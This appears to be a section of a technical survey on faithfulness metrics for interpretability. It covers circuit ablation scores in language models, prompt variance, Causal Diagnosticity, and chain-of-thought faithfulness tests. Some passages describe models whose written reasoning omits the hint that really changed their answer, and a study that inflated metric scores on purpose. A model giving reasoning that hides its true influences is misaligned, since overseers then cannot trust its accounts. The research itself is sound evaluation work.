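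- the fill-in, the size of each deleted group, the number of steps or samples, and the random seed;
- which inputs they scored, with results for each class as well as the average;
- the toolkit and its version, including every setting they left at its default.

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* is unusually open about its settings, yet it gives KernelSHAP's score on the clothes under the standard settings as 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in three others. With the lower score KernelSHAP is a clear second, and with the higher one it ties with LRP. The difference could come from a rerun, since KernelSHAP samples at random, or from a typing error. Scores for individual inputs would let readers find out which, and would also let other researchers recompute the averages by class or under another scaling.

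## Faithfulness scores for circuits inside language models

Infidelity scores changed with settings such as patch size and rescaling, which control how the tester alters the input. A circuit explains a model by its internal parts, but its score also depends on the tester's choices. Scoring a circuit means switching off parts of the model, and the tester has to choose which parts to switch off, what to put in their place and how to compare the outputs.

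In a language model, the parts are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of these parts, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. The most studied circuit is the one Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. In this task, the model should predict "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

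### Switching off everything else

To score a circuit, the tester runs the model on a prompt, ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the output with that of the intact model. For IOI the output is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If M is the intact model and F the ablated one, then

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = \frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}} \times 100$$

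If the intact model favours "Mary" by 4 and the circuit alone favours it by 3, the circuit recovers 75 per cent of the model's preference. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model, and a negative score means that it favours "John". Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 per cent. The test resembles DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure, applied to model components instead of words.

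*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind a circuit's faithfulness score. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, learned features |
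| Component: what to ablate | Nodes (a part's whole output), edges (the output as one later part receives it), branches (a whole path from input to output) |
| Fill-in value | Zero, noise, the average over many prompts, the value from another prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or only the positions where the circuit is supposed to work |
| Direction | Damage a run on the normal prompt, or repair a run on an altered prompt |
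| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. A node test leaves A's output intact for all three. An edge test leaves it intact for B and replaces it with the fill-in value for C and D. Branch tests are stricter still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out.

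Replacing a component's output with zeros removes all the information it carries, while replacing it with an average or resampled value removes only what differs between prompts and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. For indirect object identification (IOI), the altered prompts use three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so they have no single right answer.

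A circuit can be tested in four ways, by ablating or restoring either the circuit or the rest of the model. On a normal prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy the model's performance, and ablating everything else should preserve it. On an altered prompt, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring the performance back, and restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything else and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they are not equivalent, because the restored activations can still pass information through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every outside connection prevents this.

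### How the published scores moved

Miller and colleagues rescored the published IOI, Docstring and Sports Players circuits. The Docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. The Sports Players circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B. Miller and colleagues argue that scores are sensitive to all six choices, but these experiments vary only the component, the fill-in value and the token positions.

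| Circuit | Edges instead of nodes | Resampled values instead of averages | Holding the circuit to its stated token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Much higher | Lower (statistically significant for nodes only) | Higher |
| Docstring | Lower than the original test with resampling, higher with averages | Lower, for edges | Lower |
| Sports Players | Edges only | Much lower | Stated positions only |

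Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges and token positions but scored it by its nodes. The test that best fits their description gave a median score well over 100 per cent. The Docstring circuit's low scores at its stated positions suggest that its computation at other positions in the prompt is also important.

The Sports Players result shows how a fill-in value can change what a score means. Guessing among the three possible sports is right a third of the time, and the model's accuracy is roughly the same when the tester replaces every activation with an average. Resampling uses activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which adds evidence for a wrong answer, and accuracy falls to zero. The circuit also scores zero. This does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not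 claim to have the full circuit.

The IOI score also depended on smaller details. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average fill-in, and it was higher for prompts that name the giver first ("John and Mary ... John") than for those that name the giver second.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that a tester should ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, and should respect token positions if the circuit specifies them. The fill-in value depends on how the task is defined. The tester should use zeros if IOI includes working out that a name comes next, and averages if the circuit only has to choose between the names.

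The ablation method can change how two rival circuits rank, as well as their scores. The clearest evidence comes from the compiled network that computes the share of "x" tokens. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. A circuit without this connection therefore works perfectly when ablated values are resampled from other prompts, and it is the better explanation because it is smaller. The same circuit fails when ablated values are set to zero.

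Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that rely on resampling by treating the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and concluded that the algorithms missed part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and treated the resampling circuit as correct instead. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

### Two ways to average over prompts

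A full model might have logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, while a circuit has 3 and 0.3. The tester can compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, or average the logit differences first and then divide. The two procedures can rank circuits differently.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0.1 | | |
| Circuit A | 3 | 0.3 | (0.75 + 3)/2 = 1.88 | 3.3/4.1 = 0.80 |
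| Circuit B | 2 | 0.1 | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 | 2.1/4.1 = 0.51 |

A perfect score is 1. B is closer to 1 under the mean of ratios (off by 0.25, against 0.88 for A), but A is closer under the ratio of means (off by 0.20, against 0.49 for B).

Wang and colleagues calculated faithfulness as a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues switched to the mean of ratios, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

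Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) prefer the ratio of means in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The usual algorithms choose edges by their average importance over all prompts, so they look for a circuit that reproduces the model's total behaviour, and the ratio of means measures how well a circuit does this. The ratio of means also prevents prompts on which the model hardly prefers either answer from dominating the result, as the second prompt does for circuit A.

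The drawback of the ratio of means is that errors on different prompts can cancel. If the model scores 4 on each of two prompts and a circuit scores 6 and 2, the ratio is a perfect 1, although the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts. Miller and colleagues criticise the IOI circuit for matching the model on average but not on many individual prompts. One remedy would be to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the model's total score, which stops errors from cancelling and still gives weak prompts little weight. Lower is better on this measure, and it gives 4/8 = 0.5 for the cancelling circuit, 1.2/4.1 = 0.29 for A and 2/4.1 = 0.49 for B.

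### Scores that explode

Many recent studies also subtract a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the score of a circuit C in a full model G as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, which means the model with every edge ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the empty circuit. Wu and colleagues report the distance from a perfect score, which they call unfaithfulness. With the baseline written out, it is

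$$U = |1 - f| = \frac{|m(G) - m(C)|}{|m(G) - m(\varnothing)|}$$

The numerator is the circuit's error. The denominator is the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's score, which doesn't depend on the circuit being tested. For example, if the full model scores 2 and the circuit scores 1.5, the circuit falls 0.5 short of the full model.

| Empty circuit | Gap | f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
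| 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | −9 | 10 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −49 | 50 |

The circuit misses by 0.5 in every row, but its unfaithfulness rises from 0.25 to 50.

Wu and colleagues found extreme unfaithfulness scores in GPT-2's choice between singular and plural verbs. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while larger circuits reached about 80. They attribute the extreme scores to the full model's output barely changing between the normal and altered prompts. Unfaithfulness divides the circuit's error by this change, so if the change on this prompt were 0.001 in probability, an unfaithfulness of 80 would mean an error of only 0.08. Across prompts, smaller changes tended to come with higher unfaithfulness but smaller errors before division.

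A small gap explains why the number was large but not why it got worse as the circuit grew. To explain the worsening, Wu and colleagues point out that a poor circuit can agree with the model on one prompt by accident, just as two very different curves can cross at a point. They therefore report a "pessimistic" version too, which is the worst unfaithfulness at a given size or any larger one. The 31-edge circuit would score about 80 by this measure. Scores pooled over many prompts improve more steadily with size, so accidental agreement is mainly a problem for single prompts.

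The paper calls the variation between prompts "largely benign", but its own analysis suggests a qualification. When the model reacts weakly, importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. On those prompts the circuit leaves out a larger share of what the model is doing, even if the missing part is small in absolute terms.

Pooling prompts doesn't help if the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's is small for the whole dataset. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that list which object is in which coloured box and then ask about one box. The empty circuit's average score was almost equal to the full model's. The circuit found on these prompts scored 0.57 on them, and the margin of error was about 122 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, so the researchers dropped the comparison.

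### Noise from the choice of test prompts

Rai and colleagues estimated how much a circuit's faithfulness score varies with the sample of prompts, for 49 combinations of model and dataset with 200 test prompts each. They drew two random resamples of the prompts, with replacement, scored the same circuit on both and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and called the 95th percentile of the differences the noise floor. Noise floors ranged from 1.3 points, for addition on Llama-3.1-8B, to 21.9, for a task about boxes on Qwen, with a median of 5.6.

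If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a floor of 5.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. A circuit that scores 80 on one set of 200 prompts could plausibly score from about 74 to 86 on another 200, because both scores have sampling error. Using 800 prompts would halve the standard error.

The floor is probably too strict for comparing two circuits on the same prompts, because an unusually hard set of prompts is likely to lower both scores. Rai and colleagues use it for such comparisons, so they may have missed some real differences. The floor is also too lenient because it leaves out the variation from rerunning the circuit search or changing the ablation.

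### Getting the answer right and matching the model

The Docstring and Sports Players studies scored circuits by the share of correct answers. This can reward a circuit for being right where the model is wrong, although a faithful explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes. In accuracy checks by Rai and colleagues, GPT-2 got about 61 per cent of three-person IOI prompts right. Suppose the model gets 61 of 100 such prompts right. One circuit gives the model's answer on all 100, while another is right on the 39 prompts the model gets wrong and on only 22 of the other 61. Both circuits are right 61 times, but the second agrees with the model on only 22 prompts.

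The same issue arises with scores above 1. One of Rai and colleagues' circuits scored 1.25 on the box task. It ranks above a circuit that scores 0.9 if higher is better, but below it if the aim is to match the model, because it is off by 0.25 instead of 0.1.

An alternative is KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which compares the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the model's. It penalises a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. However, Wu and colleagues found that numerical rounding in Pythia-160M sometimes turned tiny probabilities into exact zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

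### Many circuits can pass the same test

Even a well-measured score may not identify a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks trained on logical functions and found many different circuits that reproduced the same network without error. In a separate study, they treated circuit discovery as a statistical estimate and found that drawing new prompts from the same source changes the circuit, and that rewording the prompts often changes it dramatically.

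Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences matter. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence, so the answer to "A B C D ... A B C" is "D". They built the sequences from tokens in four bands of training-data frequency, plus a mixed control. Three independent draws per condition for each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Yet edges specific to one band also worked on the others, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated draws from the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. As a check that the tests could detect a real difference, they were also run on small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and they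 separated the two rules. The tests could still have missed an advantage of around 1 to 3 percentage points or less for a circuit on its own band.

When measuring a circuit's faithfulness, many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, although the algorithm may have selected only one of them. They therefore score a much larger circuit than the one they report. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

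A single faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes, keeping the top 5 per cent of edges.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialised circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's task. 98 per cent of its edges appear in at least one of the specialised circuits. The mixed circuit does reproduce both behaviours, so its score is correct, but we can't tell from the score whether the model uses one mechanism or two.

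A circuit found on one dataset could fail on another dataset for the same task. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for 136 pairs of datasets that pose the same task in different ways, for example with two or three names. Both circuits worked on the other's dataset in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

This seems to contradict Makou and colleagues' result, but they changed only the vocabulary, while Rai and colleagues changed the wording, the length or the position of the answer. Rai and colleagues also found that overlap between circuits was only partly related to transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

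Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can be interchangeable, so low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself establish one of Wu and colleagues' conclusions. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different sentence patterns overlapped very little, in some cases hardly at all, and inferred that the model uses a different circuit for each pattern and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They also report one failed transfer, in which the full model favoured a plural verb by 0.12 in probability, the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, and a circuit from another sentence favoured the singular by 0.22. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests are stronger evidence that wording matters.

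### Which conclusions survive a change of method

A circuit's faithfulness percentage often changes with the method used to measure it, and even the direction of the change is hard to predict. Scoring edges instead of whole components raised the IOI circuit's score but lowered the accuracy of the copying circuits. Replacing activations outside the circuit with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages on all three circuits that Miller and colleagues rescored, but three circuits are too few to establish a rule.

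Comparisons between two circuits on the same prompts are more reliable, because both scores share the same denominator. The mixed-task result also holds up fairly well. It appeared in all ten combinations of task pair and model that Rai and colleagues tested with their main search method, EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients. With a cruder gradient method, it appeared in seven of nine. One of the exceptions was the pair in the table above, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. A method that ablates each edge directly gave the same pattern on the one pair it was feasible to test.

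Makou and colleagues also moved the cut-off for keeping an edge one step up or down. This changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three, but changed how well they transferred between bands by at most 5.5 points. A second task, subject–verb agreement, also produced different circuits that transferred broadly.

Rankings of the search methods are less stable. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG had the best average on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of finding circuits. On their copying task, however, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy in the larger models. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the output, recovered 79 to 99 per cent. They explain that picking the highest-scoring edges independently can leave edges that don't connect. Wu and colleagues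 remove such edges before scoring the circuit, so part of the difference between studies may come from how they build circuits from the importance scores.

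## Faithfulness scores for explanations that language models write

A circuit is a list of model parts, so a tester can score it by switching off the rest of the model. A tester can't do this with an explanation in words, because it gives reasons, and no part of the model corresponds to a sentence like "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer". Language models write these explanations either after the answer, to justify it (a post-hoc explanation), or before it, as steps meant to lead to the answer (a chain of thought). Both kinds can be fluent and still misdescribe how the model got its answer.

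### What the tests change

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Input edits | Adds a word or a misleading hint to the question | If the addition changes the answer, the explanation mentions it |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer becomes less probable |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer becomes less probable |
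| Adding mistakes | Swaps a word in the reasoning for its opposite | The answer becomes less probable |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | The answer stays as probable |
| Simulatability | Shows the explanation to a smaller model | The smaller model predicts the answer better than it does without the explanation |
| CC-SHAP | Computes how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation | The two patterns match |
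| Unlearning | Makes the model's weights forget a reasoning step | The answer changes |

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced the four tests that damage the reasoning. They resemble comprehensiveness, except that the tester removes the model's own writing instead of words from the input. The original versions recorded only whether the answer changed. The graded versions subtract the answer's probability after the damage from its probability before. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after its reasoning and 0.6 when a row of dots replaces that reasoning, the filler-token score is 0.3. The paraphrasing score is 1 minus the difference, because rewording the reasoning shouldn't affect the answer.

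### Editing a model to make a faithful and an unfaithful explanation

Zaman and Srivastava's framework, Causal Diagnosticity, adapts diagnosticity to written explanations by editing facts in the model. They make two copies of a model and edit one to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The metric scores this explanation and the corresponding one about a lawyer on the same copy, and a good metric should give the explanation that matches the copy's edit a higher score. A metric gets 1 point for this order, 0 for the opposite order and 0.5 for a tie, so a metric that assigns scores at random averages 0.5.

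(An earlier draft of the study gave no points for a tie. The yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.008 on fact-checking there, and scores 0.500 in the published version.)

| Task | Example question | What the two copies learn | Answer in both copies | Do the edits change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher, or a lawyer | No | Yes |
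| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | France's capital is Paris, or Lyon | France | No |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | The apple is a fruit and the dog an animal, or the reverse | 2 | No |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 3, or 4 | No | No |

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Zaman and Srivastava edited each model by putting the new fact at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to use it. They wrote explanations to fit the edits instead of using the model's own, which may not mention the fact that differs between the two copies.

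### Which metrics beat chance

Each cell gives the diagnosticity on Qwen and then on Gemma.

| Task | Filler tokens | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP, chain of thought | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | Simulatability, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.501 / 0.507 |
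| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Object counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.499 / 0.500 |
| Multi-hop | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler tokens was the only metric that scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. It beat the other chain-of-thought metrics in 29 of 32 pairwise comparisons and lost the other three on the analogies. Zaman and Srivastava report that no other metric significantly beat chance on multi-hop reasoning. They presumably mean no other chain-of-thought metric, since post-hoc CC-SHAP scored 0.658 on Gemma, more than four standard errors above 0.5 for 200 questions. Simulatability scored near 0.5 everywhere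 because its yes-or-no outcomes nearly always tie.

The filler tokens metric owes much of its lead to keeping the sign of the change in probability. Suppose the tester uses the copy that learned "researcher". The probability of "no" is 0.90 with the matching explanation, 0.55 with the "lawyer" explanation, which contradicts the prompt, and 0.75 with dots in place of either explanation. Subtracting the probability with dots gives scores of 0.15 and −0.20, so the right explanation scores higher. If the tester ignores the sign, the scores are 0.15 and 0.20, and the wrong explanation scores higher.

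Zaman and Srivastava say that this choice has a significant impact. They keep the sign because a rise in confidence after damage shouldn't count as evidence of faithfulness. In their earlier draft, which ignored the sign, paraphrasing ranked as the most reliable metric, and filler tokens scored 0.280 on fact-checking with Gemma, compared with 0.893 in the later version. The sign is probably the main reason for the difference, because CC-SHAP, which doesn't use it, has the same scores in both versions on three of the four tasks.

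The 0.75 in the example is the same for both explanations, so it cancels when their scores are compared. In this benchmark, filler tokens therefore ranks higher the explanation that leaves the model more confident in its answer. The cancellation is only approximate in the original version, because the number of dots depends on the length of the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with one short fixed string, which makes the cancellation exact whenever the model gives the same answer after both explanations. This version scored higher than the original on three tasks and about the same on object counting.

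So the benchmark's best metric ranks explanations by how strongly they influence the model's output. Agreeing with the edited fact can increase that influence, and emphatic wording may too. Pairing a plain explanation that gives the right reason with a forceful one that gives the wrong reason would show whether the metric still scores the right reason higher.

Paraphrasing often fails in the opposite direction. On object counting, with instruction-tuned Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, filler tokens scored 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903, while paraphrasing scored 0.386, 0.117 and 0.137. A score of 0.117 means the metric scored the wrong explanation higher almost nine times in ten. A small helper model did the rewording. If it garbled the text, confidence would fall most for the explanation that had raised it most. Paraphrasing counts a fall in confidence against an explanation, whereas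 filler tokens counts it in favour.

### Whether the edits work as intended

All of these scores assume that the edited model uses its new fact. Zaman and Srivastava check this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. In each pair, the matching explanation should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly every pair on fact-checking, with the next highest rates on multi-hop reasoning and object counting. On the analogies it did in fewer than half, probably because the models had already learned the capitals of well-known countries, and Zaman and Srivastava call the analogy results unreliable. Those results include filler tokens' three losses and CC-SHAP's 0.939.

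The check is weaker than it looks when the new fact is in the prompt, because a model assigns high probability to text that repeats its prompt, whether or not the repeated fact influences its answer. The evidence is better for fact-checking. An unedited model with accurate information about Rihanna would answer "yes", so a "no" suggests that the edit worked. In the other three tasks, the answer is the same with and without the edits, so the model could produce it without using them. The explanation labeled "faithful" would then misdescribe how the model reached its answer. To test this, researchers could make a similar edit that should change the answer, for example that Baldwin has nine children, and see whether the answer changes.

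Two further experiments on Qwen2.5-7B changed how the pairs were made, and a third changed the model. The table follows filler tokens through them.

| Set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt, explanations written to fit | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Fact edited into the weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Fact in the prompt, model's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
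| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |

The weight edits used MEMIT, which locates the layers that store a fact and changes them. According to the perplexity check, MEMIT worked much worse than the prompt on fact-checking, which may explain why the filler-tokens score fell to 0.498 there. But MEMIT worked better on object counting, and the filler-tokens score fell to chance there too. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method doesn't substantially affect the overall results, because the differences outside fact-checking weren't statistically significant. For someone deciding whether to use filler tokens, the individual scores matter more than the overall comparison, and they changed a lot.

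On the models' own explanations, the filler tokens metric scored at chance on all four tasks, and paraphrasing had the best overall record. This is only weak evidence against filler tokens, because the models' explanations of analogies and object counts often left out the edited fact. The two explanations in a pair may therefore have been equally faithful, in which case even a perfect metric would score about 0.5. But people want to check the models' own explanations, and the benchmark doesn't show which metric to use for those.

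It also can't be used to grade tests that edit the input, because those tests need the model to write a new explanation after each edit, which breaks the link between the explanation and the model it was made for.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests don't measure faithfulness to a model's inner workings. A model can make up a plausible explanation, and a test that uses only outputs can show only that they are consistent with each other, which Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency. Their measure, CC-SHAP, makes a finer comparison, but it also relies on how the outputs change when the input changes.

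One reply to Parcalabescu and Frank's argument is to define faithfulness by behaviour, as Shanklin and colleagues do for attributions. Outputs are then the right evidence, but one question may not provide enough. The two Rihanna models give the same answer about singing, but their different reasons should lead them to different answers about whether she appears in court. The argument is therefore strongest against tests that look at only one answer and its explanation.

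Causal Diagnosticity may offer another reply when it plants a fact by editing the model's weights. If a metric then picks the explanation that matches the planted fact, this suggests that the metric is detecting something about the model. When the fact is in the prompt instead, the wrong explanation contradicts text that the model has just read, so a pure test of consistency could also reject it. Under weight edits, the filler tokens metric scored 0.768 on analogies, which supports the reply, and 0.496 on object counting, which doesn't.

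Other researchers have accepted the criticism and looked inside the model. Unlearning does this by changing the weights. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another to see which ones affect the output. Its metric, Causal Faithfulness, measures how consistently the explanation and the answer have the same internal causes. Among models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, those that had gone through alignment tuning (training to be helpful and follow instructions) tended to score as more faithful. Agreement between internal causes is closer to what Parcalabescu and Frank ask for, but it's still a form of consistency, because the same activations could produce both an answer and a false account of it.

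### Several metrics on the same explanations

The best-known evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful comes from hint tests. The tester adds a hint to the question, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied other metrics to reasoning that had failed this test on multi-hop questions. In some models, more than half of it counted as faithful under the other metrics.

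They argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They also found that the reasoning mentioned the hint much more often when the model was allowed to write more. The measured rate of unfaithfulness therefore depends partly on the length limit the tester sets.

The hint test and the damage tests can score the same reasoning differently, and both scores can be correct. Suppose the reasoning argues for B without mentioning the professor's hint, and the model drops B when the tester replaces the reasoning with dots. The reasoning passes the filler-token test because the answer depended on it, but it fails the hint test because it leaves out why the model was arguing for B. Someone who reads reasoning to find hidden influences needs the hint test, since the filler-token test doesn't detect such omissions.

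Combining the metrics can also change how models rank, because models differ in how much of their flagged reasoning passes the other metrics. Suppose the hint test flags 40 per cent of model A's reasoning and 30 per cent of model B's. If 24 of A's 40 percentage points pass a second metric but only 3 of B's 30 do, then 16 per cent of A's reasoning fails both tests, compared with 27 per cent of B's, so B now ranks below A.

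Disagreement between metrics can also change which explanations people use. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked models' explanations with two published faithfulness metrics and put the top-ranked ones into prompts as worked examples, for four models and six benchmarks. The metrics disagreed substantially, so the examples differed, and the effect on accuracy depended on the metric, task and model. Selecting by faithfulness gave only small gains on average.

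These results are poor evidence about which metric is better, because an example can be useful even if its explanation isn't faithful. The examples also came from questions the model had got wrong, and the model then wrote a new explanation for the correct answer. It's hard to say what it would mean for that explanation to be faithful, since the model hadn't reached the answer by itself.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), by Sun, Wang and colleagues, used three models, two datasets and six metrics to test how optimising a model for one faithfulness metric affects its scores on the others. Contextual metrics change the text, and parametric metrics change the model's weights. Optimising for one contextual metric didn't always improve scores on the other contextual metrics. Optimising for parametric faithfulness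 consistently improved scores on both types, and the paper recommends it as the more reliable target.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes this work and presents it as a way to examine how reliable the metrics are. If the contextual metrics all measured one property, a real gain in that property should raise all of them. The uneven gains could mean that the metrics measure different properties, or that optimisation raised one score without making the reasoning more faithful, as Hsia and colleagues deliberately did with comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

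The consistent gains from parametric optimisation are similarly ambiguous. The study attributes them to reasoning that states facts explicitly, while the contextual gains came from better agreement between reasoning and answer. Explicit facts may improve faithfulness by making the answer depend more on the written reasoning, or they may just give every test more text to change. Running the optimised models on Rihanna-style pairs, with the facts edited into the weights, would help separate these possibilities, because the tester would know which reason each model had been given.

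## Whether a metric can be validated without ground truth

Testers score explanations with metrics because nobody knows the true explanation. A score is useful only if the metric works, so the metric needs a test, and that test can be wrong too. The meta-consistency score, for example, would give 0.875 to a metric that ignores the explanation. Exposing that fault took a further argument, which somebody could also question, so every check needs another check behind it. Proposals for ending this regress differ in what people must accept without a check.

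### The chain from data to score

Hedström and colleagues make the regress precise in their Challenge of Unverifiability. They describe evaluation as a chain from data to model to explanation to score, in which a link is verifiable if there are labels to compare it with. Comparing a model's predictions with the data's labels gives the model's error. Measuring an explanation's error would require the true explanation, which nobody has for a neural network. The metric computes its score from the explanation, so the explanation's uncertainty carries over to the score, which nobody can verify either. They conclude that testers can study a metric's reliability but not its validity.

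Testers can verify only the model's predictions. If they could also check how the model reaches them, they would have the true explanation and would not need to validate the metric without ground truth.

The last step of the argument doesn't always hold, because people can sometimes check a result without being able to check its source. Suppose an unreliable program outputs 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without understanding the program or knowing the factors beforehand. Some explanations can be checked in the same way. If an explanation of the toy review predicts that deleting phrase c lowers the score by 0.3, the tester can delete c and see the score fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

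A faithfulness score is hard to verify because people haven't agreed on what an explanation means, not because the score is computed after the explanation. Once they define the explanation as a specific claim about the model, the model's outputs determine whether the claim is true, apart from sampling error, which more runs reduce. But more computing can't show whether this is the claim users need to rely on or, for photographs, what "the image without this patch" should look like.

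### How physicists checked thermometers without a thermometer

Measuring temperature once posed the same problem, which Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls the problem of nomic measurement. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, scientists want to measure a quantity X but can't observe it, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), but testing the law would require already knowing X. Faithfulness metrics fit this description if X is faithfulness and Y is the drop in the model's score.

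Thermometers also disagreed. In one comparison, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 °C and 100 °C at the ends of the scale, but when the mercury thermometer read 50 °C, the alcohol one read 44 °C and the water one 26 °C.

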